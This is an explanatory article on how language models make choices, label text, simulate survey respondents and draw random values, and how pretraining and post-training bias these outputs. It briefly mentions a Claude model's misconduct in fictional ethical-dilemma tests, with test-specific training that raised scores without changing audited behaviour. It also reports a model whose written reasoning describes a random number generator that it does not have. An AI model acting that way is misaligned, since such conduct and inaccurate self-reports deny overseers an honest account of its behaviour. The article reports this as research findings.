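# Language models as decision-makers, classifiers and simulators: where they are reliable and where they reproduce the biases of their training

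## What does a model do when it chooses, labels, plays a part or rewrites?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and estimates how probable each possible next piece of text is. The chat assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. People use them to answer questions and write code, and also to pick one supplier out of five, sort thousands of customer messages into fixed categories, answer a survey the way a retired nurse in Ohio might, speak as a character from a novel, or tidy a clumsy paragraph. The model does all of these tasks by making this estimate repeatedly, and knowing that makes many of the odd results in each use easier to understand.

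### Scores, probabilities and a draw

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, put the usual size at tens or hundreds of thousands. At every step the model gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. That token is added to the end of the text, and the process repeats. The number of possible texts grows quickly with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of twenty tokens.

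If a shop uses a model to label a message as a complaint, a question or praise, the model might give those three words scores of 2, 1 and 0. (A real model also scores every other token, but this example treats those scores as low enough to ignore.) Softmax, the standard way to convert scores into probabilities, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The results here are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "complaint" gets a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or about two thirds.

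Temperature is a number by which the software divides every score before that conversion. In symbols, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At 1 the division changes nothing. At 0.5 the scores become 4, 2 and 0, and the leader pulls away:

| Candidate | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
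| complaint | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| question | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| praise | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, a third of the draws give this message a label other than "complaint", compared with 13 percent at 0.5. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. Temperature doesn't change the underlying scores or the order of the candidates, so lowering it makes a model more repeatable but doesn't correct it when its top candidate is wrong.

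A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software treats that setting as an instruction to take the top-scoring token every time. This should produce the same output on every run, and it usually does. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the exceptions come from the system that runs the model. Companies process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change how the arithmetic is rounded, which shifts the scores slightly. If two tokens were nearly tied, that shift can swap their order, and the model then continues from a different text. In a customer-service system, a difference of a few tokens can determine whether the system looks up an order or passes the case to a human.

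### Where the scores come from

A model acquires its scores in two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers have it predict the next token at each position in an enormous body of existing text, most of it from the web. The right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), points out that a program can learn a lot this way, including that peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*.

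The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to lower the average penalty. This average is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a phrase continues one way seven times out of ten, the best prediction gives that continuation a probability of 0.7. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards predicting accurately what people write, whether or not it is true.

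Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. According to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a base model asked for the capital of France may respond with a question about the capital of Germany, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text.

Post-training is the later work that turns this predictor into something that answers. Developers use three main methods, often in sequence:

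- In supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, they show the model instructions paired with good responses and train it to imitate them.
- In preference tuning, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A second model that has learned to predict people's verdicts often does the judging.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results.

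Each method can introduce its own bias. A model trained by imitation picks up the habits of whoever wrote the examples. Verma warns that a model standing in for human judges can reward flattery and padding, and a checking program can rigorously test the wrong thing.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed to explain a model's behaviour from the task it learned, the examples it learned from and its architecture. They predicted, among other things, that models would be more accurate when the right answer is itself a probable piece of text. By "training distribution" they meant the examples, which they took to be Internet text. They left post-training for later work because they conjectured that pretraining, the much longer first stage, does more to shape a model.

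That starting point was reasonable in 2023 but is now too narrow. The length of a training stage is a poor guide to its influence, since the comparatively short second stage is what stops the model from answering one quiz question with another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The training distribution therefore has to include everything a model met in both stages (web pages, example answers, people's ratings and scored tasks) and how often it met each. Ratings belong on the list even though nobody asks the model to predict them as text, because they change how probable a whole style of answer becomes.

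### One process, several jobs

Labelling shows the mechanism most clearly. Jurafsky and Martin give a model the unfinished text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The more probable word becomes the label. The software can also restrict the model to permitted continuations, a technique that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists as grammar-constrained decoding. This ensures only that the answer has the right form, so a message that fits none of the categories will still be assigned one.

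A model chooses in the same way. The user lists the options as A, B and C and words the prompt so that a letter should come next. The score for each letter depends on the merits of the options, but also on their order, their names, the phrasing of the question and everything else in the prompt, and no separate part of the model assesses the merits alone.

To have a model play a character, the operator usually describes the character in a system prompt, which is text that the software places before the user's input. The model continues with what such a speaker would probably say. Simulating a survey respondent works the same way, except that the model answers a questionnaire. The description narrows the range of probable answers, and the model fills in missing details from patterns in its training data. For example, it does this when asked about bus fares if the prompt describes a retired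 nurse but doesn't include her view of them.

When a model returns a corrected paragraph, it has generated the whole paragraph again, token by token, with the original as part of its input. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a system prompt for a grammar checker that tells the model to correct a text while keeping its meaning as close to the original as possible. A human editor given that job would change a few words and leave the rest alone. The model has to reproduce every token of a sentence to leave it unchanged, even if the sentence needed no correction.

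### Writing before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they give an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares answers with and without this step, using a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without written reasoning answered that it was a sugar cube and then explained how well that fitted. A reasoning model worked through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

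Each written step joins the text from which the model predicts the next token, so the final answer is still a prediction, now based on the riddle plus a page of notes. The sugar-cube model wrote its explanation after answering, so the explanation could not affect the answer. Written reasoning also gives the model more rounds of computation and lets it split a task into smaller parts. It has clearly improved results in mathematics and logic, where someone can check each step, but it can also drift off the problem or repeat itself. It is less clear how much it should help with a survey answer or a line of dialogue, because an opinion has no intermediate results to verify.

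Reasoning also changes when chance affects the answer. The notes are themselves a series of random draws, as Hydari and Iqbal stress, and by the time the model reaches its answer they may have left only one plausible token. In that case, the draw that decided the answer happened earlier, in the notes. The notes are output too, rather than a transcript of the calculation, and nothing guarantees that they mention what shifted the scores toward that answer.

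### What "reliable" means in each use

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure reliability separately from accuracy. One of its scores is consistency, which equals (2p − 1)² for a system that succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs. A system that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

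A model is reliable as a classifier when its labels are correct. To test whether it can identify complaints, for example, people label a sample of messages using a written definition of a complaint, then compare the model's labels with their own. It also helps if the model's stated confidence is accurate, so that labels given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time and a person can recheck the doubtful ones.

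Choices often have no single correct answer, as when two suppliers are both defensible. But a model's choice should stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the order of the list or the wording of the request. Rabanser and colleagues test rewording by dividing the accuracy after a paraphrase by the accuracy before it, which suits tasks with a correct answer. Even there, the ratio can miss many changes, since ten answers that go from right to wrong cancel out ten that go from wrong to right. When there is no correct answer, one has to count the choices that changed.

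A simulated group has to give the same spread of answers as the real population, with the same shares for and against and the same minority views. Characters and rewrites should be faithful to a source. A detective from a novel should know what the detective knows in the book and talk accordingly, and an edited paragraph should still say what its writer meant. A rewrite that changes nothing is perfectly faithful, so fidelity, like consistency, is not enough by itself.

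The same answers from a model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Say that 60 percent of a town's residents favour a new bus lane and 40 percent oppose it. A researcher asks a model a thousand times to answer as a resident, varying the wording of the question and the order of the options, and it answers "favour" every time. The model's choice is perfectly stable. "Favour" is also the best guess about any single resident when nothing else is known about them, and it will be right 60 percent of the time. But the answers are useless as a description of the town's opinion, because they leave out the 40 percent who oppose the lane.

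Temperature can distort the spread of answers in a simulated town even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of zero turns them into 1 and 0, and even a temperature of 0.5 turns them into 0.69 and 0.31. Restoring the true spread makes the model less accurate about individual residents. A model that draws "favour" 60 percent of the time, independently of which resident it stands in for, matches individual residents in only 52 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), whereas one that always answers "favour" matches 60 percent. Labelling messages therefore calls for a low temperature, while simulating a town calls for one that preserves the spread.

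### Two meanings of "bias"

In statistics and psychology, a bias is a systematic error, one that consistently goes in the same direction. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, use the word in this sense when they discuss biases in probabilistic reasoning, such as giving an event and its opposite probabilities that persistently fail to add up to one. A tendency to choose whichever option is listed first is also a bias in this sense, even if no social group is involved. Averaging over many draws evens out random variation but does not remove the bias.

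In public debate, "bias" usually means unequal treatment of groups of people, but it can also mean systematic error. The two can occur together, and either can occur alone. A model that marks every job application two points too low is systematically wrong but treats everyone alike. If it instead marks men one point too high and women one point too low, it treats them unequally, though its average error may be zero.

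An example from Jurafsky and Martin separates the two more sharply. A model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors only with male pronouns. If most such sentences in its training text do continue with "he", then a high probability for "he" is a correct prediction about that text, not a statistical error. But if the same model drafts a letter about a professor without information on the professor's sex, it will tend to use the wrong pronoun when the professor is a woman. Showing that a model marks applications too low requires a set of correct marks for comparison. Unequal treatment can be detected without one, when two applications that differ only in the applicant's name receive different scores.

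## Why do answers lean towards what was common in training?

If a prompt doesn't specify a professor's sex, a model predicts best by following the frequencies in its training text. But models also lean towards common answers when the prompt contains everything needed to determine the answer, even on tasks like counting letters, where only one answer is right. Pretraining makes models more likely to produce common text, and post-training can strengthen this tendency, partly because people who rate responses tend to like familiar text.

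### The head start

McCoy and colleagues derive the head start from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining new evidence with what was already probable. Applied to a language model, the rule is

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well a candidate answer fits the input. The prior, P(output), is how common that answer is in text, whatever the input.

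Suppose a model has to read a smudged surname on a delivery form. The marks fit "Smyth" four times as well as "Smith", but "Smith" is ten times as common in the training text. The odds are then 10 to 4 in favour of "Smith", a probability of 71 percent. At temperature zero the model writes "Smith" every time. It would write "Smyth" only if the marks favoured it by more than 10 to 1.

This reasoning is sound if the company's customers have the same mix of surnames as the training text. If half of the relevant customers are called Smyth, the right probability for "Smyth" is 80 percent, and the model's lean is an error. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but in the second it applies surname frequencies from the training text to a different population.

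On a task with a single correct answer, the prior should have no effect, because every wrong answer has a likelihood of zero. McCoy and colleagues argue that a model's estimates are never that exact, so wrong answers keep a little likelihood, and a large enough prior can make one of them the most probable answer. They claim only that a model should behave as if it computed the prior and the likelihood separately, not that it actually does so.

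To test whether a model does better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, researchers used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The most common version on the web, rot-13, moves letters 13 places. The researchers took sentences from a news site, then made improbable ones by swapping in unlikely words and shuffling the order. Decoding takes the same steps for both, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable one. Ku and colleagues report a similar gap when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent when the answer was 29, a number that people write less often.

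Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13. With a shift of 12, which is over a hundred times rarer on the web, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English, as we would expect if the model relies on its prior when the evidence is weak, and this makes the error harder for a user to notice than a garbled string would be.

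Those results come from GPT-4 in 2023, which answered without writing out any reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. Reasoning raised accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap between them.

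The effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared in o1-preview, which did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with the letter i, it sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It also used far more tokens on some rare tasks even when its accuracy didn't suffer. It scored 100 percent at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 percent from the second letters, but the second-letter version took many more tokens.

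### How raters' taste can sharpen the distribution

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that what they call typicality bias leads assistants to give similar answers even when many different ones would be acceptable, such as telling the same coffee joke five times out of five. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar material that is easy to process, so raters comparing two responses should tend to rate the more conventional one higher.

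*Verbalized Sampling* models the rating of a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the response's real merit, π_ref is the probability that the base model gives it, and ε is noise. The base model's probability stands in for familiarity, and α is the weight that raters put on it. Preference tuning then looks for a model that earns high ratings without moving too far from the base model, and a number β sets the penalty for moving. The best solution is

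π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If raters judged on merit alone, α would be zero and training would multiply each base probability by exp(r_true / β). The familiarity term also multiplies it by exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is the base probability raised to the power α/β. The total exponent on the base probability is then 1 + α/β, which is above 1 whenever α is positive.

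Suppose three equally good jokes have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α equals β, so γ is 2. The merit term is the same for all three jokes, so it cancels.

| Joke | Base probability | Squared | After rescaling to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The chance that two people asking for a joke get the same one rises from 38 to 50 percent. For one-token answers, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 has exactly the same effect, but here post-training has built it into the model's weights. As γ grows, the probability of joke A approaches 100 percent, although nobody thinks it is better than the others.

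The merit term matters when one answer is right. In the surname example, the base model favoured "Smith" by 2.5 to 1, and squaring those odds gives 6.25 to 1, or a probability of 86 percent. But if raters know the name is Smyth and reward it, the merit term favours "Smyth". An advantage of 2β in r_true multiplies the odds for "Smyth" by e², or 7.39, which is just enough to put it ahead. So post-training can correct a lean towards the common answer when raters or checking programs can identify the right one. When they can't, or when no answer is right, the same training makes the lean stronger.

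There is fairly good evidence that raters prefer typical responses. In the HelpSteer dataset, people rated correctness and helpfulness separately, so Zhang and colleagues could compare 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses to the same prompt. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when one base model was used to measure typicality and 0.65 with another. A response's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when its difference in typicality from the other response was one standard deviation above the average rather than one below. However, equally correct responses can differ in other merits. A typical response may also be clearer, in which case raters are right to find it more helpful.

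The size of the sharpening is also hard to work out from this estimate. The fitted α is a weight on the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of only about 0.003 on the total. If β were 0.1, the exponent would be 1.03, whereas putting 0.57 straight into the formula would give 6.7. So the ratings show that people lean towards the familiar, but not that they do so strongly enough to make a model tell one joke over and over.

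Zhang and colleagues also offer a remedy, verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several responses with a probability for each and draws from those. In creative writing this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for a single response. But most of the gain on jokes came from asking for a list. The diversity score was 30.0 for single jokes, 58.8 for a plain list of five and 62.5 for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found verbalized sampling no better overall than asking a model for all the answers it can give. Since an ordinary list works nearly as well, the remedy's success is weak evidence that typicality bias is the cause.

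### Comparing a base model with its post-trained version

To find out which stage of training a bias comes from, researchers give the same task to a base model and to the assistant made from it. Any bias already in the base model comes from pretraining, and any that appears or grows only in the assistant comes from post-training. When an open model family includes a checkpoint from every stage, researchers can also see which stage changed the bias.

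The comparison needs care because a base model may fail a task simply by not following instructions. Researchers therefore set the task as text to be continued and read off the probabilities of the permitted answers. They also have to use the same prompt and temperature for both models. The companies behind the best-known assistants generally don't provide access to their base models, so most of this evidence comes from small open models.

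Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to draw answers in stated proportions, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to match those proportions, so a model that always answered A in this example would score 0.30. Qwen2.5-7B already had an average error of 0.20 as a base model, and this rose to 0.54 after instruction tuning.

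They also checked whether any further training would have had the same effect. A version of Qwen2.5 that had continued pretraining on a very large amount of code had an error of 0.17, slightly lower than the original base model's, so the damage came specifically from training on instructions. In another test, they added different proportions of the weight changes from post-training to a base model, and the error rose with the proportion. At 125 percent, it exceeded the released model's error.

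These comparisons limit how much of the change the typicality account can attribute to raters' taste, because the error also rises without preference tuning. In Mistral-7B, whose published recipe has no stage of training on human preferences, it rose from 0.20 to 0.45. In OLMo-2, an open family with a checkpoint for each stage, it rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning raised it to 0.41 and reinforcement learning to 0.44.

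Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested three versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
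|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order, but lost diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the example answers. Think learned from the written reasoning of two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider mix of sources. Indeed, Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some of the diversity Think had lost. Raters' taste could account for much of the 23 percent that Instruct lost in preference tuning, but it can't directly explain the 62 percent that Think lost before that stage.

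Another possible cause of lost diversity is "sharpening", which does not require raters. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists it beside typicality bias. Roughly, training strengthens answers that the model already produces often, because those get the most chances to earn a reward. Olmo 3 Instruct fits this description on school mathematics problems, where reinforcement learning alone reduced diversity by 37 percent of the base model's level.

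Some of the lost diversity was worth losing, because a base model that gets many problems wrong gives varied answers partly by making different mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83 percent of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38 percent remained on a set of short programming problems. In story writing, where they couldn't separate right from wrong, both assistants beat the base model in over 97 percent of comparisons, though their writing was much more alike.

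*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested small models from two open families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training. It measured how predictable each stage's stories were to a base model from the other family. After supervised fine-tuning, the stories were 9 percent less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 25 percent less for Zephyr. Preference tuning made them no more predictable by this measure. The models at each stage also judged which of two stories was better. Although training had made their own stories more predictable, it barely changed how much they favoured the more predictable story in a pair. The estimated shifts were all below one percentage point, but with only ten writing prompts, the true shift could be as large as five points on the most different pairs.

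The two sources also interact. In the typicality formula, the exponent acts on the base model's probabilities, so post-training amplifies whatever pretraining made common. Even if the lean is small in the base model and large in the assistant, pretraining is still partly responsible because it set the direction.

### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

Few researchers can compare base and post-trained versions of the strongest commercial models, but anyone can test whether those models lean towards a known text. The test is to change a detail in a famous puzzle so that the usual answer is wrong, then see whether the model gives that answer anyway. In Bayesian terms, the famous version has a large prior, and the changed detail is the only evidence against it, since nearly every word of the new puzzle still fits.

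Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made easy versions of 97 well-known puzzles. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, and proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead, the problem is trivial, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all end up maroon. Models that did well on the originals often failed the easy versions, reusing steps from the famous solution.

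To check whether the models were failing at the logic, which was easy, the researchers moved 64 of the altered puzzles to new settings, such as football fans who switch teams when they meet. Every model did better on these than on the same puzzles in their original settings. The models could solve the problem, but its resemblance to a famous puzzle was leading them to wrong answers.

More recent models still show the effect. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The models averaged 85 percent on the real riddles and 51 percent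 on the altered ones, while a hundred people averaged 51 percent on the real riddles and 81 percent on the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered versions came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

Models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two largest drops, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest and was right 91 percent of the time over both sets. A strong model can therefore largely avoid the error, but general ability doesn't guarantee that it will.

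Fascendini and colleagues also linked the errors to memorization. They gave each model the first 40 percent of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. General weakness at riddles can't explain that pattern, since it would lower performance on both versions.

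Giving the usual answer to a slightly altered riddle is a reasonable bet about what a stranger meant to type, just as "Smith" is a reasonable reading of the smudge. Riddle-shaped questions nearly always contain a trick, and someone who types an almost exact copy of a famous riddle may have made a slip. But the bet doesn't help a user who changed the detail on purpose, such as a lawyer asking about a standard contract with one unusual clause.

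None of the nine models used its reasoning mode in that experiment, so the results may overstate the problem for people who switch it on. The evidence on how much reasoning helps has changed over time. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made subtle changes to 158 school-level problems and found drops of more than 60 percent even for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Longer reasoning had no apparent benefit. By August 2026, *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reported that reasoning narrowed the gap for every model it covered but closed it for none. It changed one condition in a scientific problem so that the textbook method no longer applied. The researchers calculated beforehand the wrong number the textbook method would give, and in the clearest case seven of nine model configurations returned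 exactly that number.

The models still didn't check whether the usual method applied. If the written reasoning starts with the textbook method, every later step follows from it, and more steps only carry out the wrong method more carefully. Reasoning helps most when something in it draws attention to the changed condition. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions that are mostly not altered classics, shows how uneven the benefit can be. Claude Opus with extended thinking did best on questions that invite a false default assumption, at 87 percent, but GPT-5.4 with thinking did worst of all the models on questions that depend on a negation or an exception, at 47 percent.

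We can't tell from these tests which stage of training is responsible. The riddles are common on the web, so pretraining is the obvious candidate, but post-training on puzzles with known answers would reward the same tendency.

### How far post-training carries

Developers might hope to remove the lean towards answers that were common in training by rewarding correct but uncommon ones in post-training. Whether this works depends on how far the training generalizes beyond its examples. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published two relevant findings about alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model behave well.

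*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models, using a test that puts the model in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on cases resembling the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits of the model's behaviour. Training the model to advise other people on their dilemmas carried over much better, and nearly eliminated its own misconduct on the test. Documents explaining the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well.

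Jack Lindsey (December 2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues had to choose their training material carefully to get a broad effect, and the most direct choice failed.

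Neither work measured the lean towards common answers, so applying their findings here goes beyond the evidence, but the same thing could easily happen. A developer might train a model on altered riddles until it stopped looking for tricks, and the model might still apply the textbook method to a scientific problem with an unusual condition. A higher score on altered riddles would therefore be poor evidence that the lean had gone. Testing the model on kinds of altered problems that were not in that training would give better evidence.

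## Can a model make a random choice?

Some tasks have no best answer and require a random choice. Two customers with equal claims to the last concert ticket need a fair tie-break. Quiz writers have to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D, or pupils can gain marks by guessing the most common letter. In rock-paper-scissors, the only safe plan against a good opponent is to choose each move at random with equal probability, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. A simulated town divided over a bus lane needs the right share of residents on each side.

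Stating the odds of an outcome and choosing an outcome at those odds are different tasks. A model states that a coin is fair by giving a high probability to the words "50 percent". To simulate a flip, it has to give "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.5 each, and the software then picks one at random. Either result is acceptable in a single reply, so an error shows up only over many calls.

Jang and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-4o on five sets of odds. When they asked the model to write out the probabilities, it misplaced 3 percent of the probability on average. When they asked for one draw per call, it misplaced 52 percent. Told to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, the model answered A in all 200 calls, and swapping the two percentages made it answer B. So the odds in the prompt affected the answer only by determining which option was more likely.

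### A thousand separate calls

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked models for one random value per call, over 1,024 calls with no record of earlier draws. The targets were an even spread over the digits 0 to 9, an even spread over all numbers between 0 and 1, and a normal distribution (a bell curve). They used goodness-of-fit tests to compare the results with each target. The p-value from such a test is the probability that a perfect sampler would stray at least this far from the target by chance, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as a failure. Across two Qwen and two Gemini models, the highest p-value on any target was about 10^-42.

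A tiny p-value is strong evidence that a bias exists, but not that it is large, because even a slight bias produces a tiny p-value after enough calls. Here the bias was also large. The models favoured 7, 42 and values near the middle of the range. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time it was asked to pick a number from 1 to 100. GPT-4o picked 42 in 78 percent of Jang and colleagues' calls, and when they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 percent of calls.

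Some of the models' favourites depended on the order of the list. Given "left, right, up, down, fire", the models tended to choose "up". When Gu and colleagues reordered the list to "up, down, left, right, fire", the models favoured "left" and "right" instead. In both cases, the favoured words were in the middle of the list.

Stronger and newer models have the same problem. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions. Ten of the models failed on all 15 distributions when each draw was a separate call. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Claude 4.6 returned the same whole number between −10 and 10 every time and kept repeating one four-digit PIN. Kimi K2.5 spread its numbers fairly evenly when asked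 in English but gave only one number when asked in Chinese.

Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities, but when Gu and colleagues tried settings from 0 to 2, none passed the tests for either the digits or the bell curve. At settings up to 10, the models still failed and often broke the required format. The scores that Jang and colleagues read from GPT-4o help explain why. On some targets, the top two options were 14 or more points apart. For odds of 70 to 30, the gap divided by the temperature has to equal ln(70/30), or about 0.85, so a gap of 14 needs a temperature of about 16.5. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at 16.5 the model would also sample from thousands of irrelevant tokens.

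Changing the temperature can't correct a model that favors the wrong option. *Sample What You Say* describes a coin that should land heads once in 200 flips, for which Qwen2.5-1.5B gave heads a probability of 0.68. Temperature doesn't change which option is more likely, so it can't bring the probability of heads below one half.

Written reasoning didn't fix the problem either. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described an internal random number generator that had produced a 3. The model has no such generator, and it then answered 8.

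### When someone can exploit the pattern

Gu and colleagues illustrate the possible harm with a security agent that inspects one of four servers, A to D, on each request. An attacker observes the agent's habits, then attacks one server, and succeeds unless the agent is inspecting it. If the least-watched server receives a fraction p_min of the inspections, the attacker's best success rate is 1 − p_min. The agent's best defence is to inspect each server 25 percent of the time, which limits the attacker's success rate to 75 percent.

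The model's instructions were to choose each server with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit it. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose C 70.0 percent of the time, B 29.7 percent, A 0.2 percent and D 0.1 percent. It inspected D about once, so an attack on D would succeed 99.9 percent of the time. The attacker's best success rate was also 99.9 percent against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 96.6 percent against Gemini 3 Flash.

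The bias helps only an attacker who has watched long enough to learn the pattern, as these rates assume. An attacker who picks a server at random succeeds 75 percent of the time against any patrol, however uneven, because the four servers' shares of the patrol always average 25 percent.

In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3.5-9B to spread the correct answers to medical questions evenly over four letters. The model put 64 percent of them at C and 3 percent at A, so a pupil who always marked C would get nearly two thirds of the questions right without reading them.

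### Base models come closer to even odds

To see whether post-training contributes to the bias, Gu and colleagues switched off reasoning and read the probability of each digit directly from base models and their post-trained versions. For OLMo3-7B, the percentages were:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
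| Post-trained | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 69.4 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Making the odds even would require moving 11 percent of the base model's probability, compared with 65 percent of the post-trained model's. Qwen3-8B showed a similar difference: the base version gave each digit a probability of 5 to 14 percent, while the post-trained version gave a single digit 66 percent.

So most of the concentration comes from post-training. Gu and colleagues suggest that models favour 7 and 42 because these numbers are common in training data. If they mean pretraining text, this can't be the whole explanation, since the OLMo base model chose 7 only slightly more often than a uniform random choice would.

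Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, made the same comparison for 15 small open models, computing the exact probability of each whole number from 1 to 30. Instruction tuning made the probabilities less even in all 15. It also changed the most likely number in 12 of them, so it did more than sharpen the base model's probabilities, which would have raised them all to the same power and kept their order. In gemma-3-4b, the probability of 17 rose from slightly under 1 in 30 to more than 99.9 percent. In Qwen3-1.7B, the most likely number changed from 17 to 15.

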